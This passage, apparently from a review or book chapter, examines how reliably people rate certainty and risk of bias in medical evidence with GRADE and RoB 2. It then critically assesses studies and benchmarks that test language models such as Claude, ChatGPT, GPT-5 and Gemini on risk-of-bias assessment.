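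The choice between plain and weighted kappa can greatly change the measured agreement. If two raters use each of the four grades equally often, agree exactly on 60 outcomes out of 100 and differ by one level on the other 40, their plain kappa is 0.47 and their weighted kappa is 0.84.

### Agreement on GRADE ratings

People who helped to develop GRADE ran one of the more favourable tests. In *The GRADE approach is reproducible in assessing the quality of evidence*, Mustafa, Santesso and colleagues (2013) asked 10 students of health research methods and 15 members of the GRADE working group to assess the evidence for 16 outcomes. After two training exercises, each person recorded an overall impression and then rated the evidence with GRADE. The reliability of the impressions was 0.31 among the students and 0.27 among the working group members. With GRADE, it rose to 0.66 and 0.72.

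The specialists' first impressions agreed no better than the students' did, so the gain probably came from the shared procedure rather than expertise. Some may have come from looking at the same evidence a second time.

Mustafa and colleagues give these figures for "two individual raters". That could mean how well one person's rating matches another's, or how reliable the average of two people's ratings is. The difference is large, and the study's other results point to the average. If one rater has reliability *r*, the average of *k* raters has reliability

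*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*),

which is known as the Spearman-Brown formula. If 0.66 and 0.72 describe averages of two, then a single student has a reliability of 0.49 and a single working group member 0.56. The formula then predicts 0.74 and 0.79 for three raters, and 0.80 and 0.84 for four. Mustafa and colleagues report 0.80 and 0.74 for three raters, and 0.84 and 0.79 for four. These match the predictions to within 0.01 if the order of the two groups is reversed, so the abstract probably lists the working group before the students at that point.

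Meader and colleagues support this reading by describing agreement between individuals in both groups as moderate. Kappas from 0.41 to 0.60 are usually called "moderate", and those from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". If this reading is right, only about half of the variation in one trained person's ratings reflects differences in the evidence.

Xie and Machado (2021), in *Clinimetrics*, conclude from the study that two independent raters are enough. They also report a kappa of 0.40 for the first version of GRADE, when raters had much less guidance.

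Raters have agreed less when grading evidence for their own reviews. In *From the Trenches*, Hartling, Fernandes and colleagues (2012) had two people independently grade the evidence in each of three reviews from their research centre. The raters all had at least four years' experience of systematic reviews. The table shows kappas, except where one or both raters gave the same answer every time. In those cases it shows the percentage of ratings on which the pair agreed, because kappa is useless there. It is always 0, or 0 divided by 0 if both raters gave that same answer throughout.

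| | Bronchiolitis (51 assessments) | Rotator cuff tears (24) | Pain after hip fracture (36) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall grade | 0.44 | 58% | 0.18 |
| Risk of bias | 0.41 | 33% | 0.06 |
| Inconsistency | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.79 |
| Indirectness | 41% | 100% | 100% |
| Imprecision | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.21 |

If the reviewers had pooled the trials, the raters usually called them "inconsistent" when I² was above 50% and "consistent" when it was below 20%. Some of the best agreement in the table therefore comes from this rule of thumb, which *Core GRADE 3* now discourages.

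The raters often had nothing comparable for imprecision. Many clinical fields have no accepted figure for the smallest effect that matters, and when nobody had pooled the trials, the raters had no single confidence interval to compare with a threshold. It was also unclear whether the usual sample-size rules applied to a finding of no difference.

Hartling and colleagues also found that raters disagreed about when to use the lowest rating. Some gave a "low" rating if there was any evidence, even a single study, and kept "very low" for outcomes with none. Two raters who differed on this could agree about every flaw in the evidence and still give different grades.

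Studies differ on which domains raters judge most consistently. *Automating Quality Assessment of Medical Evidence in Systematic Reviews* cites another study in which raters were most consistent when downgrading for imprecision and risk of bias. The same overview reports that agreement on overall grades ranges from fair to substantial.

The difference between Hartling's 0.44 and Mustafa's 0.72 may come partly from how agreement was calculated, so it is weak evidence that ordinary reviewers are much less reliable than the working group. Hartling and colleagues mention no weighting for near misses, and the imaginary raters above scored 0.47 or 0.84 on identical ratings, depending on that weighting. Some of the difference also comes from comparing a single rater with an average of two. The 0.18 for the hip fracture review is harder to attribute to differences in method.

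Colleagues can also agree very well. In *Concerns of Using Large Language Models in Health Care Research and Practice*, a 2026 review of reviews, one reviewer's GRADE ratings had kappas of 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0 with those of three colleagues. People on the same team can settle their conventions in advance, so such figures are a poor guide to how a different team would rate the same evidence.

### Agreement on risk of bias

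Raters using RoB 2 can agree poorly, even though it has factual questions and fixed rules. In *The revised Cochrane risk of bias tool for randomized trials (RoB 2)* (Minozzi, Cinquini and colleagues, 2020), four raters independently applied the tool to the primary outcome of each of 70 trials. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.16 for the overall judgment (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.24). Assessing each outcome took an average of 28 minutes.

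Agreement was best for the randomization process domain, with a kappa of 0.45. Kappa was 0.30 for selection of the reported result, 0.22 for missing outcome data and 0.04 for deviations from the intended treatments (when raters assessed the effect of being assigned to a treatment). Kappa can be low when most ratings fall in one category, so the 0.04 doesn't necessarily mean that the raters disagreed on most trials. Still, disagreement about one domain can change the overall judgment. The difficulties Minozzi and colleagues list include unfamiliar terminology, the wording of the signalling questions and the raters' poor knowledge of the trials' subject matter.

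More detailed instructions help raters agree, but they take time to prepare. In *Reliability of the revised Cochrane risk-of-bias tool for randomised trials (RoB2)* (Minozzi, Dwan and colleagues, 2022), four raters assessed 16 trials for a Cochrane review of cannabis for multiple sclerosis. On the first five trials, their agreement on the overall judgment was slightly worse than chance, with a kappa of −0.15. They then wrote an implementation document with instructions for answering each signalling question for this disease and treatment. The initial assessments and the document together took about 40 hours. Afterwards, kappa was 0.11 for the first five trials and 0.42 for the other 11, and the average time per trial fell from 168.5 minutes to 41.

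The 0.42 comes from different trials, so it does not cleanly measure the document's effect. The comparison on the same five trials, where agreement went from −0.15 to 0.11, is fairer, but the sample is very small and the raters had already seen those trials once. Practice and a different mix of ratings could each explain part of the rise.

A team that writes an implementation document also settles questions in its own way, as Crocker's team did with its cut-offs. Two teams with different documents could each reach excellent internal agreement and still give the same trial opposite ratings.

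Armijo-Olivo, Ospina and colleagues, in *Poor reliability between Cochrane reviewers and blinded external reviewers*, measured agreement between teams directly. Two outside reviewers, who did not know the Cochrane ratings, assessed 109 physical therapy trials from 17 Cochrane reviews and agreed on a joint rating for each. The weighted kappa between the joint ratings and the Cochrane ratings was 0.02 for overall risk of bias, barely better than chance. Across individual domains the median was 0.19, and the highest was 0.62, for random sequence generation. The study used Cochrane's original risk-of-bias tool and trials from one field, so the 0.02 is not an estimate for RoB 2. But both teams produced the kind of ratings that systematic reviews publish.

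To see where raters disagree, *RoBuster* (Dhrangadhariya, 2026) had two experts highlight the passages in trial reports that supported their answers to RoB 2's signalling questions. The measure of overlap, F1, is 0% when the experts mark nothing in common and 100% when they mark exactly the same words. In an earlier pilot on 10 trials, without extra instructions, the overlap was 10.87%. The team then drew 27 flowcharts showing where to look and how to answer, and the overlap on 9 trials was 28.01%.

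Those 9 trials were not the 10 from the pilot, so some of the rise may come from the choice of trials. The flowcharts also included instructions on how much text to mark, such as a sentence or a whole table. For the question of whether the groups differed at the start of the trial, the overlap rose from 20% to 91% after the experts were told to mark the whole table of patients' characteristics. The experts marked more of the same text, but they did not necessarily agree more in their judgments.

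For the answers themselves, Dhrangadhariya reports a kappa of 0.412, using a version of kappa that ignores how common each answer is. That is weak agreement on the study's own scale, but moderate on the more usual one. There is no comparable figure from before the flowcharts were introduced, so the study does not show that visual instructions increased agreement between the experts' judgments.

For one trial, both experts highlighted the same line, which showed that investigators had data for 69 of 71 people in one group and 64 of 67 in the other. When asked whether this was "nearly all" participants, one expert answered "yes" and the other "no". They disagreed only because "nearly all" had not been defined, so the team set a threshold of 95%. The investigators had data for 96% of participants across both groups, which makes the answer "yes".

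Definitions help less when a question asks about something nobody observed. The two experts agreed on 8 of the 9 trials about whether the data were nearly complete, but on only 3 about whether the missing data could depend on the patients' true outcomes. They also often agreed on questions about deviations from the intended treatments, but mostly because both found no information. A model could match them on those questions by answering "no information" every time.

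### Which rating counts as correct?

Testing a person or a model on this task requires a reference standard, a set of ratings to treat as correct. Published reviews are the most convenient source because they contain thousands of ratings. *Real‐world evaluation* notes that a rating in a Cochrane review is probably already a consensus between two reviewers, but Armijo-Olivo's agreement figure of 0.02 came from comparing one consensus with another. A model that disagrees with a published rating may therefore be right.

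Consensus helps somewhat. Mustafa and colleagues report that reliability did not improve when pairs of raters agreed on a joint rating. Meader and colleagues, describing the same study, say that among working group members, the joint ratings of two pairs agreed more closely than the ratings of two individuals. Both statements can be true if a joint rating is about as reliable as the average of two separate ratings, which is more reliable than one person's rating. In that case, discussion improves reliability no more than averaging would. Averaging also keeps a record of the disagreement, which a published consensus usually omits.

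Close agreement does not make a rating right, either. Llewellyn and colleagues tested a semi-automated version of GRADE in which a reviewer answers a checklist and software turns the answers into a grade. Two reviewers who used it separately had a weighted kappa of 0.79 for the overall grade. But on another 15 reviews, the tool's grades had a weighted kappa of only 0.11 with those of an experienced member of the GRADE working group. The tool was usually stricter, partly because it added up small concerns that the expert thought too minor to count. After the team changed how the tool treated inconsistency and unclear reporting, its kappa with the expert rose to 0.35, with a very wide confidence interval. The team measured that rise on the same 15 reviews in which it had found the problems, so 0.35 probably overstates how well the revised tool agrees with the expert.

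The low agreement doesn't show that the expert was right either. Mustafa, Santesso and colleagues (2012) say in *The Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation Reliability Study (the GRADERS)* that close calls are hard to account for when raters must choose one of four categories. Two raters who both think the evidence lies on the border between moderate and low hardly disagree, but they can still give different ratings because they have to pick one.

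### The ceiling that an unreliable reference sets

Errors in the reference standard limit how well even a perfect grader can score. Suppose that each outcome has a true grade *T*, expressed as a number, and that the reference rating is *T* plus a random error *e* that has nothing to do with *T*. The reliability of the reference is the share of its variance that comes from *T*:

ρ = var(*T*) / (var(*T*) + var(*e*)).

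A perfect grader would report *T* every time. Its correlation with the reference would be

var(*T*) / (sd(*T*) × sd(*T* + *e*)) = √ρ.

With a reliability of 0.72, the ceiling is √0.72, or about 0.85. Statisticians call this effect attenuation. If 0.72 is the reliability of an average of two raters, as the arithmetic above suggests, the 0.85 applies to a reference made the same way. The ceiling is 0.75 for a reference from a single working group member, with a reliability of 0.56, and 0.70 for a reference from a single student.

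Two human raters with reliability 0.56 would correlate with each other at 0.56, while a perfect grader would correlate with either of them at 0.75. A model that makes fewer random errors than people do should therefore agree with them better than they agree with one another.

But the ceiling holds only if the raters' errors are independent, and raters who learned from the same handbook can share a mistake. Suppose that the reference ratings have a variance of 1, of which 0.50 comes from the real strength of the evidence, 0.22 from a habit that all the raters share, such as marking down every unblinded trial, and 0.28 from individual error. The raters still correlate with one another at 0.72, because the shared habit raises their agreement. A grader that followed only the evidence would correlate with the reference at √0.50, or 0.71, while one that also copied the habit would reach 0.85 despite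 being the worse judge of the evidence.

A model can also score above the ceiling if it memorized the ratings in the published reviews during training. It can then reproduce the individual errors in those ratings, and its correlation with the reference can approach 1. A score above the ceiling on a large test is therefore a reason to suspect copying, but on a small test it may be luck.

The argument also assumes that a true grade exists. Anna and Ben differ because they want different things from an inhaler, so part of what the formula counts as error is a difference in values. If the person asking for a grade states the threshold, that part should shrink and the ceiling should rise. The ceiling of 0.85 applies to correlation for raters and outcomes like Mustafa's, not to kappa or the percentage of exact matches. It would be lower if the outcomes had nearly the same true grade, because the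 raters would have less real variation to detect.

### Do later trials bear the grades out?

When raters disagree, later trials could in principle be used to test whose ratings are more accurate, without relying on anyone's opinion. If high certainty means that an estimate is probably close to the truth, estimates with high grades should change less than those with lower grades when new trials arrive.

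Gartlehner, Dobrescu and Evans (2015), in *Assessing the Predictive Validity of Strength of Evidence Grades*, tested whether grades predict how stable an estimate will be as more trials are added. They took 50 bodies of evidence that Cochrane authors had graded high, each with more than eight randomized trials, and pooled the trials in order of publication. They stopped at various points, such as after the first four or six trials, which gave them 160 partial bodies of evidence. Thirteen professional reviewers graded these without knowing the final results. Two reviewers graded each one independently, with an intraclass correlation of 0.56, and then resolved their differences. Gartlehner and colleagues called an early estimate stable if it was similar in size to the final estimate, using three definitions of "similar", and if both estimates were statistically significant or neither was.

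In an earlier survey, 208 experts had expected at least 86% of high-grade estimates to stay stable. The actual figures were 71%, 76% and 76% under the three definitions. The experts had also expected no more than 33% of estimates with the lowest grade to stay stable, but even under the strictest definition 54% did. Moderate-grade estimates stayed stable about as often as expected.

The researchers used the C index to measure how well the grades separated stable estimates from unstable ones. The index is the chance that a randomly picked stable estimate has a higher grade than a randomly picked unstable one, with a tie counting as half. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The grades scored between 0.56 and 0.58.

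That looks very bad for GRADE, but the test had weaknesses. Only 17 of the 160 bodies of evidence initially received a high grade, so the shortfall amounts to 12 or 13 stable estimates where the experts' figure implied about 15. More seriously, every body of evidence in the sample later earned a high grade. Treatments whose early results did not hold up, or whose evidence never improved, were less likely to be included, which probably made the low grades look too pessimistic. The final pooled result also included the early trials, which tends to make any early estimate look stable.

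A later study avoided the first of those selection problems by following ordinary reviews forward. Djulbegovic, Koletsi and colleagues, in *High certainty evidence is stable and trustworthy*, took 150 Cochrane reviews that their authors had updated with new data between 2016 and 2021. They checked whether the main result kept its direction and its statistical significance:

| Original grade | Reviews | Result unchanged |
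|---|---|---|
| High | 29 | 93% |
| Moderate | 45 | 75.6% |
| Low | 48 | 64.6% |
| Very low | 28 | 75.0% |

High grades did much better here than in the 2015 test. The three lower grades did not distinguish stronger evidence from weaker, and evidence graded very low held up as often as evidence graded moderate. The C index for this table comes to about 0.60, only slightly above Gartlehner's figures, because most of the reviews had one of the three lower grades.

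Part of the advantage of high grades comes from how raters assign them. Raters mark down imprecise estimates, so an effect with a high grade usually has a confidence interval far from no effect, and a few more trials are unlikely to overturn its significance. A small, inconclusive body of evidence with a low grade can easily remain inconclusive after an update and count as unchanged. Djulbegovic and colleagues also found that the median change in the odds ratio was 1.06-fold for high-certainty evidence and between 1.12-fold and 1.33-fold for the three lower grades, again with no consistent order among the three.

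A stable estimate can still be wrong. If every trial of a treatment is unblinded and measures pain, new trials of the same kind can keep producing the same biased estimate. A rater would be right to mark that evidence down, but a test of stability would count the rating as too harsh. Even without such biases, a low grade means only that the true effect *may* differ substantially from the estimate, so one estimate holding up doesn't show that the grade was wrong. Over a few hundred outcomes, later trials can show whether estimates a rater graded "high" hold up more often than those the same rater graded "low", but they can't establish the correct grade for any single outcome.

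## How well models judge the risk of bias in single studies

Researchers test language models against ratings that people have already made, because later trials can't settle whether a particular study deserved its rating. They give a model a trial report and a prompt explaining the risk-of-bias tool, and the model returns a judgment for each domain, usually with a reason. They then compare its judgments with those in a Cochrane review that covered the same trial. Sahu (2026), in *Five methodological considerations for validating LLMs in risk of bias assessment*, calls these ratings a problematic reference standard because people agree poorly when they use RoB 2.

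The experiments differ in what the model is given to read. Cochrane reviewers can consult a trial's protocol, supplements and related papers, while a model may see only the methods section. The choice of trials matters too. *Human Versus Artificial Intelligence*, which compared ChatGPT with Cochrane authors, excluded reviews of traditional medicine because reporting and trial design vary so much in that field. Excluding them probably made the task easier.

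### Early results

According to *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments*, an early study by Honghao Lai and colleagues (2024) reported accuracy above 85%. But the study covered only 30 trials, and the investigators supplied the human ratings themselves. They also used a modified version of Cochrane's original tool, which relies on facts that a report states explicitly.

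RoB 2 was harder for models to apply. In *Exploring the potential of Claude 2 for risk of bias assessment*, Eisele-Metzger, Lieberum and colleagues (2025) ran Claude 2 on 100 trials from 78 Cochrane reviews. They wrote a separate prompt for each domain, ran every prompt three times and took the most common answer. They didn't name RoB 2 in the prompts, to make the model less likely to recall published ratings from its training data. Claude 2 matched the Cochrane authors on 41% of overall judgments, with a weighted kappa of 0.22. Kappa for individual domains ranged from 0.10 for selection of the reported result to 0.31 for missing outcome data. Switching to Claude 3 or to other prompts made little difference.

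*Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias* (Rose, Bidonde and colleagues, 2025) mentions a much larger study by Šuster and colleagues (2024), in which models generally did no better than trivial baselines. The simplest baseline, giving every trial the most common rating, is hard to beat, and most studies don't report it.

### Comparing models with a constant answer

Rose and colleagues tested ChatGPT-4o in February 2025. They took one trial from each of 100 randomly selected Cochrane reviews, used 25 trials to choose a prompt and tested it on the other 75. All 75 reviews had used Cochrane's original tool, whose middle rating is "unclear" instead of "some concerns". They gave ChatGPT only the methods text. Its overall rating matched the reviewers' in 38 of the 75 trials (51%), with a kappa of 0.22.

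| Cochrane reviewers' rating | ChatGPT: low | ChatGPT: unclear | ChatGPT: high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Unclear | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| High | 12 | 13 | 28 |

Rating every trial high-risk would have matched 53 of the reviewers' 75 ratings, or 71%, though with a kappa of 0. ChatGPT's ratings were still somewhat informative. Of the 30 trials it rated high, the reviewers had rated 28 high. Its "low" ratings were much less useful. Of the 24 trials it rated low, the reviewers had rated 7 low and 12 high.

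The restriction to methods text probably explains much of this. A methods section describes a trial's plan, but not how many patients dropped out or which planned results the investigators never published. It does normally describe the randomization, and ChatGPT agreed with the reviewers on that domain in 79% of trials, with a kappa of 0.54.

Rose and colleagues also had ChatGPT assess every trial a second time, using the same input. It gave the same overall rating in 75% of cases.

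They argue that even modest agreement could save work. If one person and ChatGPT each rate every trial and a second person settles the disagreements, 51% agreement means 1.49 human assessments per trial, compared with 2.19 when two people who agree 81% of the time do the rating. But by the same calculation, random ratings would also save work. At the 37% agreement expected by chance, each trial would need 1.63 human assessments. The saving comes from removing a person, and the calculation ignores cases in which the remaining person and the model agree on a wrong rating.

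Huang, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials*, gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet the full reports of 40 trials and had it rate their risk of bias with RoB 2. They compared its ratings with those in the Cochrane reviews and with the consensus of three trained reviewers who rated the trials anew. Half of the trials came from reviews of the effect of being *assigned* to a treatment, and half from reviews of the effect of *adhering* to it. RoB 2 has different questions about deviations from the intended treatments for the two effects.

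The table shows how often three other sources agreed with the three reviewers. The "constant answer" is the reviewers' most common rating, given every time.

| | Constant answer | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Cochrane reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomization process | 55% | 85% | 80% |
| Deviations (assignment) | 55% | 65% | 85% |
| Deviations (adherence) | 95% | 55% | 95% |
| Missing outcome data | 70% | 84% | 85% |
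| Measurement of the outcome | 50% | 76% | 68% |
| Selection of the reported result | 55% | 94% | 78% |
| Overall (assignment) | 75% | 65% | 85% |
| Overall (adherence) | 100% | 70% | 100% |

Claude did clearly better than always giving the same answer on four of the five domains, but not on the overall judgment, which is what most readers of a systematic review look at. All 20 of the adherence trials were high-risk overall, but Claude rated only 70% of them that way. Huang, Lai and colleagues found that when Claude gave a judgment directly, it often departed from RoB 2's rules and tended towards "some concerns". When they used a spreadsheet to apply the rules to Claude's answers, the share rated high-risk rose to 90%.

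On three domains, Claude agreed with the reviewers more often than the Cochrane authors did. This may reflect shared conventions more than skill. Like Claude, the reviewers used only the main text of each report, and the team had refined the prompt on six other trials that the same reviewers had rated. Some Cochrane authors followed the official guidance and trusted experienced trials networks to have randomized properly, so Claude sometimes matched the reviewers on ratings that departed from the guidance.

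Claude's answers to the signalling questions matched the reviewers' 83% of the time. The errors were quite basic. In one case it quoted a sentence that said a psychologist had generated the random list with Excel's RAND function, then answered that there was no information about how the investigators generated the sequence. It also misread how many people had entered and finished some trials, so it got the wrong percentage of missing data and answered later questions incorrectly. When patients rated their own symptoms, it confused the patients with the outcome assessors.

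Huang, Lai and colleagues suggest that 83% agreement is comparable to human reliability, citing the kappa of 0.16 that Minozzi and colleagues found for RoB 2, but percentage agreement and kappa are on different scales and can't be compared directly. The time saving is easier to accept. Claude took 1.9 minutes per trial, while the reviewers took 31.5.

### GPT-5 and the ratings of one review

Newer models have done better on the overall judgment. Liang, Sheffield and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination*, tested three OpenAI models on 97 trials from a 2023 Cochrane review of mental-health programmes run by primary-care and community health workers. They gave the models each trial's report and measured agreement with the Cochrane ratings using linear weighted kappa.

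| | GPT-3.5 (January 2024) | o3-mini (January 2025) | GPT-5 (August 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomization process | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Deviations from intended treatments | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Missing outcome data | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Measurement of the outcome | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Selection of the reported result | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Overall | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.78 |

GPT-5's overall kappa of 0.78 is by far the highest in these studies. GPT-3.5 does about as well as GPT-5 on three domains. Oddly, GPT-5 has a large lead only in the overall judgment, which is supposed to follow from the domain judgments.

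The domain rows probably reflect answers to signalling questions rather than domain judgments, which may be part of the explanation. GPT-5 matched the reviewers exactly on 64% of ratings for randomization. With that much exact agreement on a three-level scale, linear kappa can reach only about 0.66, not 0.70, even if every mismatch is just one level apart. A kappa of 0.70 is possible on the six-point scale that Liang and colleagues used for answers to signalling questions. That scale is questionable, because it places "no information" next to "no" and far from "yes".

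For the overall judgment, GPT-5 matched the reviewers exactly on 91% of ratings, o3-mini on 77% and GPT-3.5 on 74%. Liang and colleagues also merged neighbouring ratings to calculate a two-way accuracy. GPT-5 and o3-mini both score 100% on this measure, even though 23% of o3-mini's original ratings differed from the reviewers'. Two-way accuracy on individual domains ranges from 78 to 98%, although the paper's abstract gives 90 to 98%.

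GPT-5 may combine the domains the way these reviewers did. The review's published ratings may also have been in its training data. These explanations are hard to tell apart with trials from only one review. There is better evidence that reasoning through the problem helps. When Liang and colleagues reran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, its two-way accuracy across all items fell from 89.5% to 77.7%.

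The study's main aim was to check whether trial reports support the models' answers. For each signalling question, a keyword search picked the five passages from the report that best matched the question, the model's answer and its explanation. GPT-5 then decided whether those passages supported the answer. It found support for 64% of its own answers and for a slightly smaller share of the other models' answers. Liang and colleagues call the remaining answers hallucinations.

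Calling these answers "hallucinated" is too strong. The share of supported answers rose when the search supplied three passages instead of one, and again with five, so some of the "hallucinated" answers probably had support elsewhere in the report. Many correct answers in RoB 2 also depend on something being absent. If a report mentions no departures from the protocol, "probably no" can be a sensible answer, but there may be no passage to quote for it. The rate of unsupported answers is still useful for deciding which ones a person should check, as long as it isn't read as an error rate.

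### Consistency with RoB 2's rules

A model can give the same rating as a reviewer without following the tool. Most test sets can't reveal this because they contain only the final rating for each domain, as does the main task in RoBBR, a benchmark built on Cochrane's original tool. By contrast, *ROBOTO2* (Chintalapati, Lai and colleagues, 2025) collected 8,954 answers to RoB 2 signalling questions for 521 reports of trials in children. However, its annotators had suggestions from a language model for part of the work, which could bias the reference answers towards those that models tend to give.

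LogiMed-RoB, a benchmark that Huang, Tang and colleagues built from written-out RoB 2 rules, tests the steps between answering the signalling questions and rating the risk of bias. It covers 860 trials in two parts. The RoB 2 part has 626 results from 201 trials, with 22 signalling questions for each result. The other part, based on the original tool, has 1,048 judgments from 659 trials. Huang, Tang and colleagues tested ten models on it, including GPT 5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

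These are the newest models in any of the studies discussed here, but the results may still understate what the leading models of December 2026 can do. Other studies are more out of date. Lai, Lin and Liu (2026) published *Evaluating the Accuracy of Large Language Models in Risk-of-Bias Assessment*, a study of 29 trials, in September 2026, but they had carried it out by February 2025.

For RoB 2, the benchmark has three checks. Some signalling questions apply only after certain earlier answers, and a model should answer "not applicable" in exactly the cases where they don't apply. Its judgment for each domain should be the one that the rule gives for its own answers. Its overall judgment should equal its worst domain judgment. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, had these scores:

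| | Each item separately | Every item in an assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional questions (10 per assessment) | 98.88% | 88.99% |
| Domain judgments (5) | 87.61% | 46.75% |
| Overall judgment (1) | 99.64% | 99.64% |
| All three checks together | | 45.13% |

Small error rates add up when an assessment has many steps. If a model answers each of ten conditional questions correctly 98.88% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will answer all ten correctly in 89% of assessments (0.9888¹⁰). The final 45.13% is 250 of the 554 results for which Gemini returned usable output. Gemini 3 Flash was fully consistent in 38% of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 30% and GPT 5.1 in 24%. Four of the six models with downloadable weights were below 2%.

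The checks compare a model's judgments with its own answers, whether or not those answers are right, so these figures don't measure accuracy. In Trial A of the inhaler, for example, investigators had outcome data for only 83% of participants. A model that misread the report, answered that the data were nearly complete and rated this domain low-risk would be wrong, but the checks would count it as consistent. If another model answered all four questions correctly and then wrote "some concerns" instead of "high", they would count it as inconsistent, even though its judgment would be closer to the right one.

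Huang, Tang and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro's domain judgments matched the published expert ratings 67.9% of the time, or 70.8% when code derived the judgments from the model's answers. For GPT 5.1, both figures were about 55%.

Most of the drop to 45% comes from one domain, although the paper attributes it to a "catastrophic" compounding of errors. Gemini's consistency was only 58% for deviations from the intended treatments, compared with 95% for randomization, 88% for missing data, 97% for outcome measurement and 99% for selection of the result. Multiplying the five gives 47%, close to the 45% of assessments that were consistent in all five domains. Without the deviations domain, the product would be 81%.

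The benchmark's rule for that domain may itself be wrong. In one case that the paper presents as a failure, Gemini answered that patients and staff knew who was getting which treatment, that no deviations arose because of the trial, and that the investigators had used an appropriate analysis, and it rated the domain low-risk. Huang, Tang and colleagues say the rules require "some concerns". But in Cochrane's official *RoB 2.0 guidance 2019*, that combination of answers leads to low risk, so Gemini's rating was correct.

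The mistake may be confined to that example. But if the scoring program uses the same rule, it penalizes models for correctly rating many trials without blinding, and the 45% figure is too low. There is some evidence against this. For this domain, the judgments that code derived from Gemini's answers matched the experts' judgments in 68% of cases, compared with 56% for Gemini's direct judgments. An overly strict rule should have reduced agreement, unless the experts also tended to mark down unblinded trials.

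Two of the paper's other examples of rule-breaking are also debatable. In one, Gemini rated four domains "some concerns" and the overall result "high" risk. The benchmark's rule allows only "some concerns" in that case, but RoB 2 lets assessors choose "high" when several domains raise concerns. In the other, Gemini answered "no information" when asked whether there was evidence that missing data had not biased the result, then answered the next question instead of skipping it. The official rule doesn't cover a "no information" answer to that question, and continuing is the more cautious choice.

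Huang, Tang and colleagues also conclude that the stronger models often reach the right domain judgment through faulty logic, but their counts do not support this. For selection of the reported result, they list 174 cases in which exactly one of Gemini's two judgments, the direct one and the one derived by rule, was correct. They also report that the two judgments were identical in 99.1% of 554 cases, so there can be only about five such cases.

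Nobody has run the same checks on human reviewers, so it is unclear how bad 45% is. The benchmark would also count every permitted override of a rule as an inconsistency. Still, models with near-zero scores are plainly not applying the tool. Llama 3.3 70B never handled all ten conditional questions correctly in any of its 626 assessments.

### Correct ratings counted as guesses

The second part of LogiMed-RoB tests whether models base their ratings on the right text. A model receives a short list of numbered sentences from a trial report, picks the ones that bear on a possible bias, and gives a rating. Huang, Tang and colleagues compare its choice with the sentences that human experts quoted, using the Jaccard index:

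overlap = sentences that both chose / sentences that either chose.

The paper calls a correct rating a "blind guess" if the overlap is below 0.8. Between 32% and 48% of all the models' answers were blind guesses. The paper presents this as a sign that models rely on patterns learned in training instead of the evidence.

The threshold is so strict that, unless the experts quoted at least four sentences, the model has to choose exactly the same set to avoid being called a guesser. If the experts quoted three sentences and the model picks those three and one more, the overlap is 3/4, which still fails. Human experts would often fail too, judging by how little the two experts' highlighted passages overlapped in Dhrangadhariya's study.

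In the paper's sensitivity analysis, Gemini 3 Flash's blind guess rate fell from 46% at a threshold of 0.8 to 3% at 0.1. In nearly all of the cases counted as blind guesses at 0.8, it had therefore picked at least one of the sentences that the experts quoted.

The model's evidence can be better than the experts' even when the two don't overlap. One blind guess concerns bias from incomplete outcome data in a trial of doxycycline for bullous pemphigoid, a blistering skin disease. The experts picked a sentence about the investigators' decision to recruit 256 patients. Gemini 3.1 Pro picked two more relevant sentences, on how the investigators filled in missing data and which patients they included in the analysis. The experts and Gemini both rated the risk as low.

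The opposite measure, the "reasoning failure" rate, has a similar problem. It is the share of wrong ratings among answers that meet the 0.8 threshold, and it ranged from 19% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 40%. In the paper's example, both the experts and Gemini quoted a sentence acknowledging that a trial of the diabetes drug vildagliptin was open-label, meaning that people knew which treatment they were getting. Gemini rated the risk high and the experts rated it low. The experts may have thought that knowing the treatment could hardly affect the outcome, a laboratory count of cells in the blood, which is reasonable but doesn't follow from the quoted sentence.

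One model's accuracy was 61% when the researchers gave it only the sentences the experts had quoted, and 64% when it also had the surrounding text. The researchers suggest that the quotations leave out context needed for the rating. If so, a model's failure to reproduce them is weak evidence that it guessed. In all ten models, overlap with the experts' quotations was higher for correct ratings than for wrong ones (an average of 0.69 versus 0.45 for Gemini 3.1 Pro), which is a better indication that the text matters.

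### Why some domains are harder

No domain is consistently the hardest for models. Outcome measurement was GPT-5's worst domain in Liang and colleagues' study, with a kappa of 0.31, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's best in LogiMed-RoB, where 84% of its judgments matched the experts'. Gemini's agreement with the experts in the other domains was 71% for randomization, 69% for selection of the reported result, 60% for missing data and 56% for deviations.

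Some of the difference may come from comparing kappa with percentages. Outcomes also differ in how much judgment they require. If the outcome is death, it hardly matters who knew which treatment a patient received. In trials of mental-health programmes, participants often report their own mood or distress, and they usually know whether they took part in the programme. The assessor must then decide whether this knowledge *could* have influenced their answers and whether it *probably* did.

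People disagree about that as well. In Huang, Lai and colleagues' sample, some Cochrane authors saw no problem as long as the data collectors were blinded, but the three reviewers thought that patients' knowledge of their treatment was enough to cause one. Since all the trials in Liang's study came from one review, GPT-5's low kappa may partly reflect a convention of that review team that was missing from the prompt.

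Deviations from the intended treatments are hard to judge because the tool counts only some of them. Under Cochrane's rules for the effect of assignment, it doesn't count a patient stopping a drug because of side effects, since that would happen in ordinary care. If a patient feels unlucky to be in the comparison group and seeks the new treatment elsewhere, the deviation counts because the trial itself caused it. Trial reports often don't explain why patients changed treatment, so a model has to guess, as a human reviewer does.

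When assessing bias from missing data, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made errors in arithmetic and in guessing why people had left the trial. It was less than 70% accurate in judging whether the missing data *could* depend on patients' true outcomes and whether it probably *did*.

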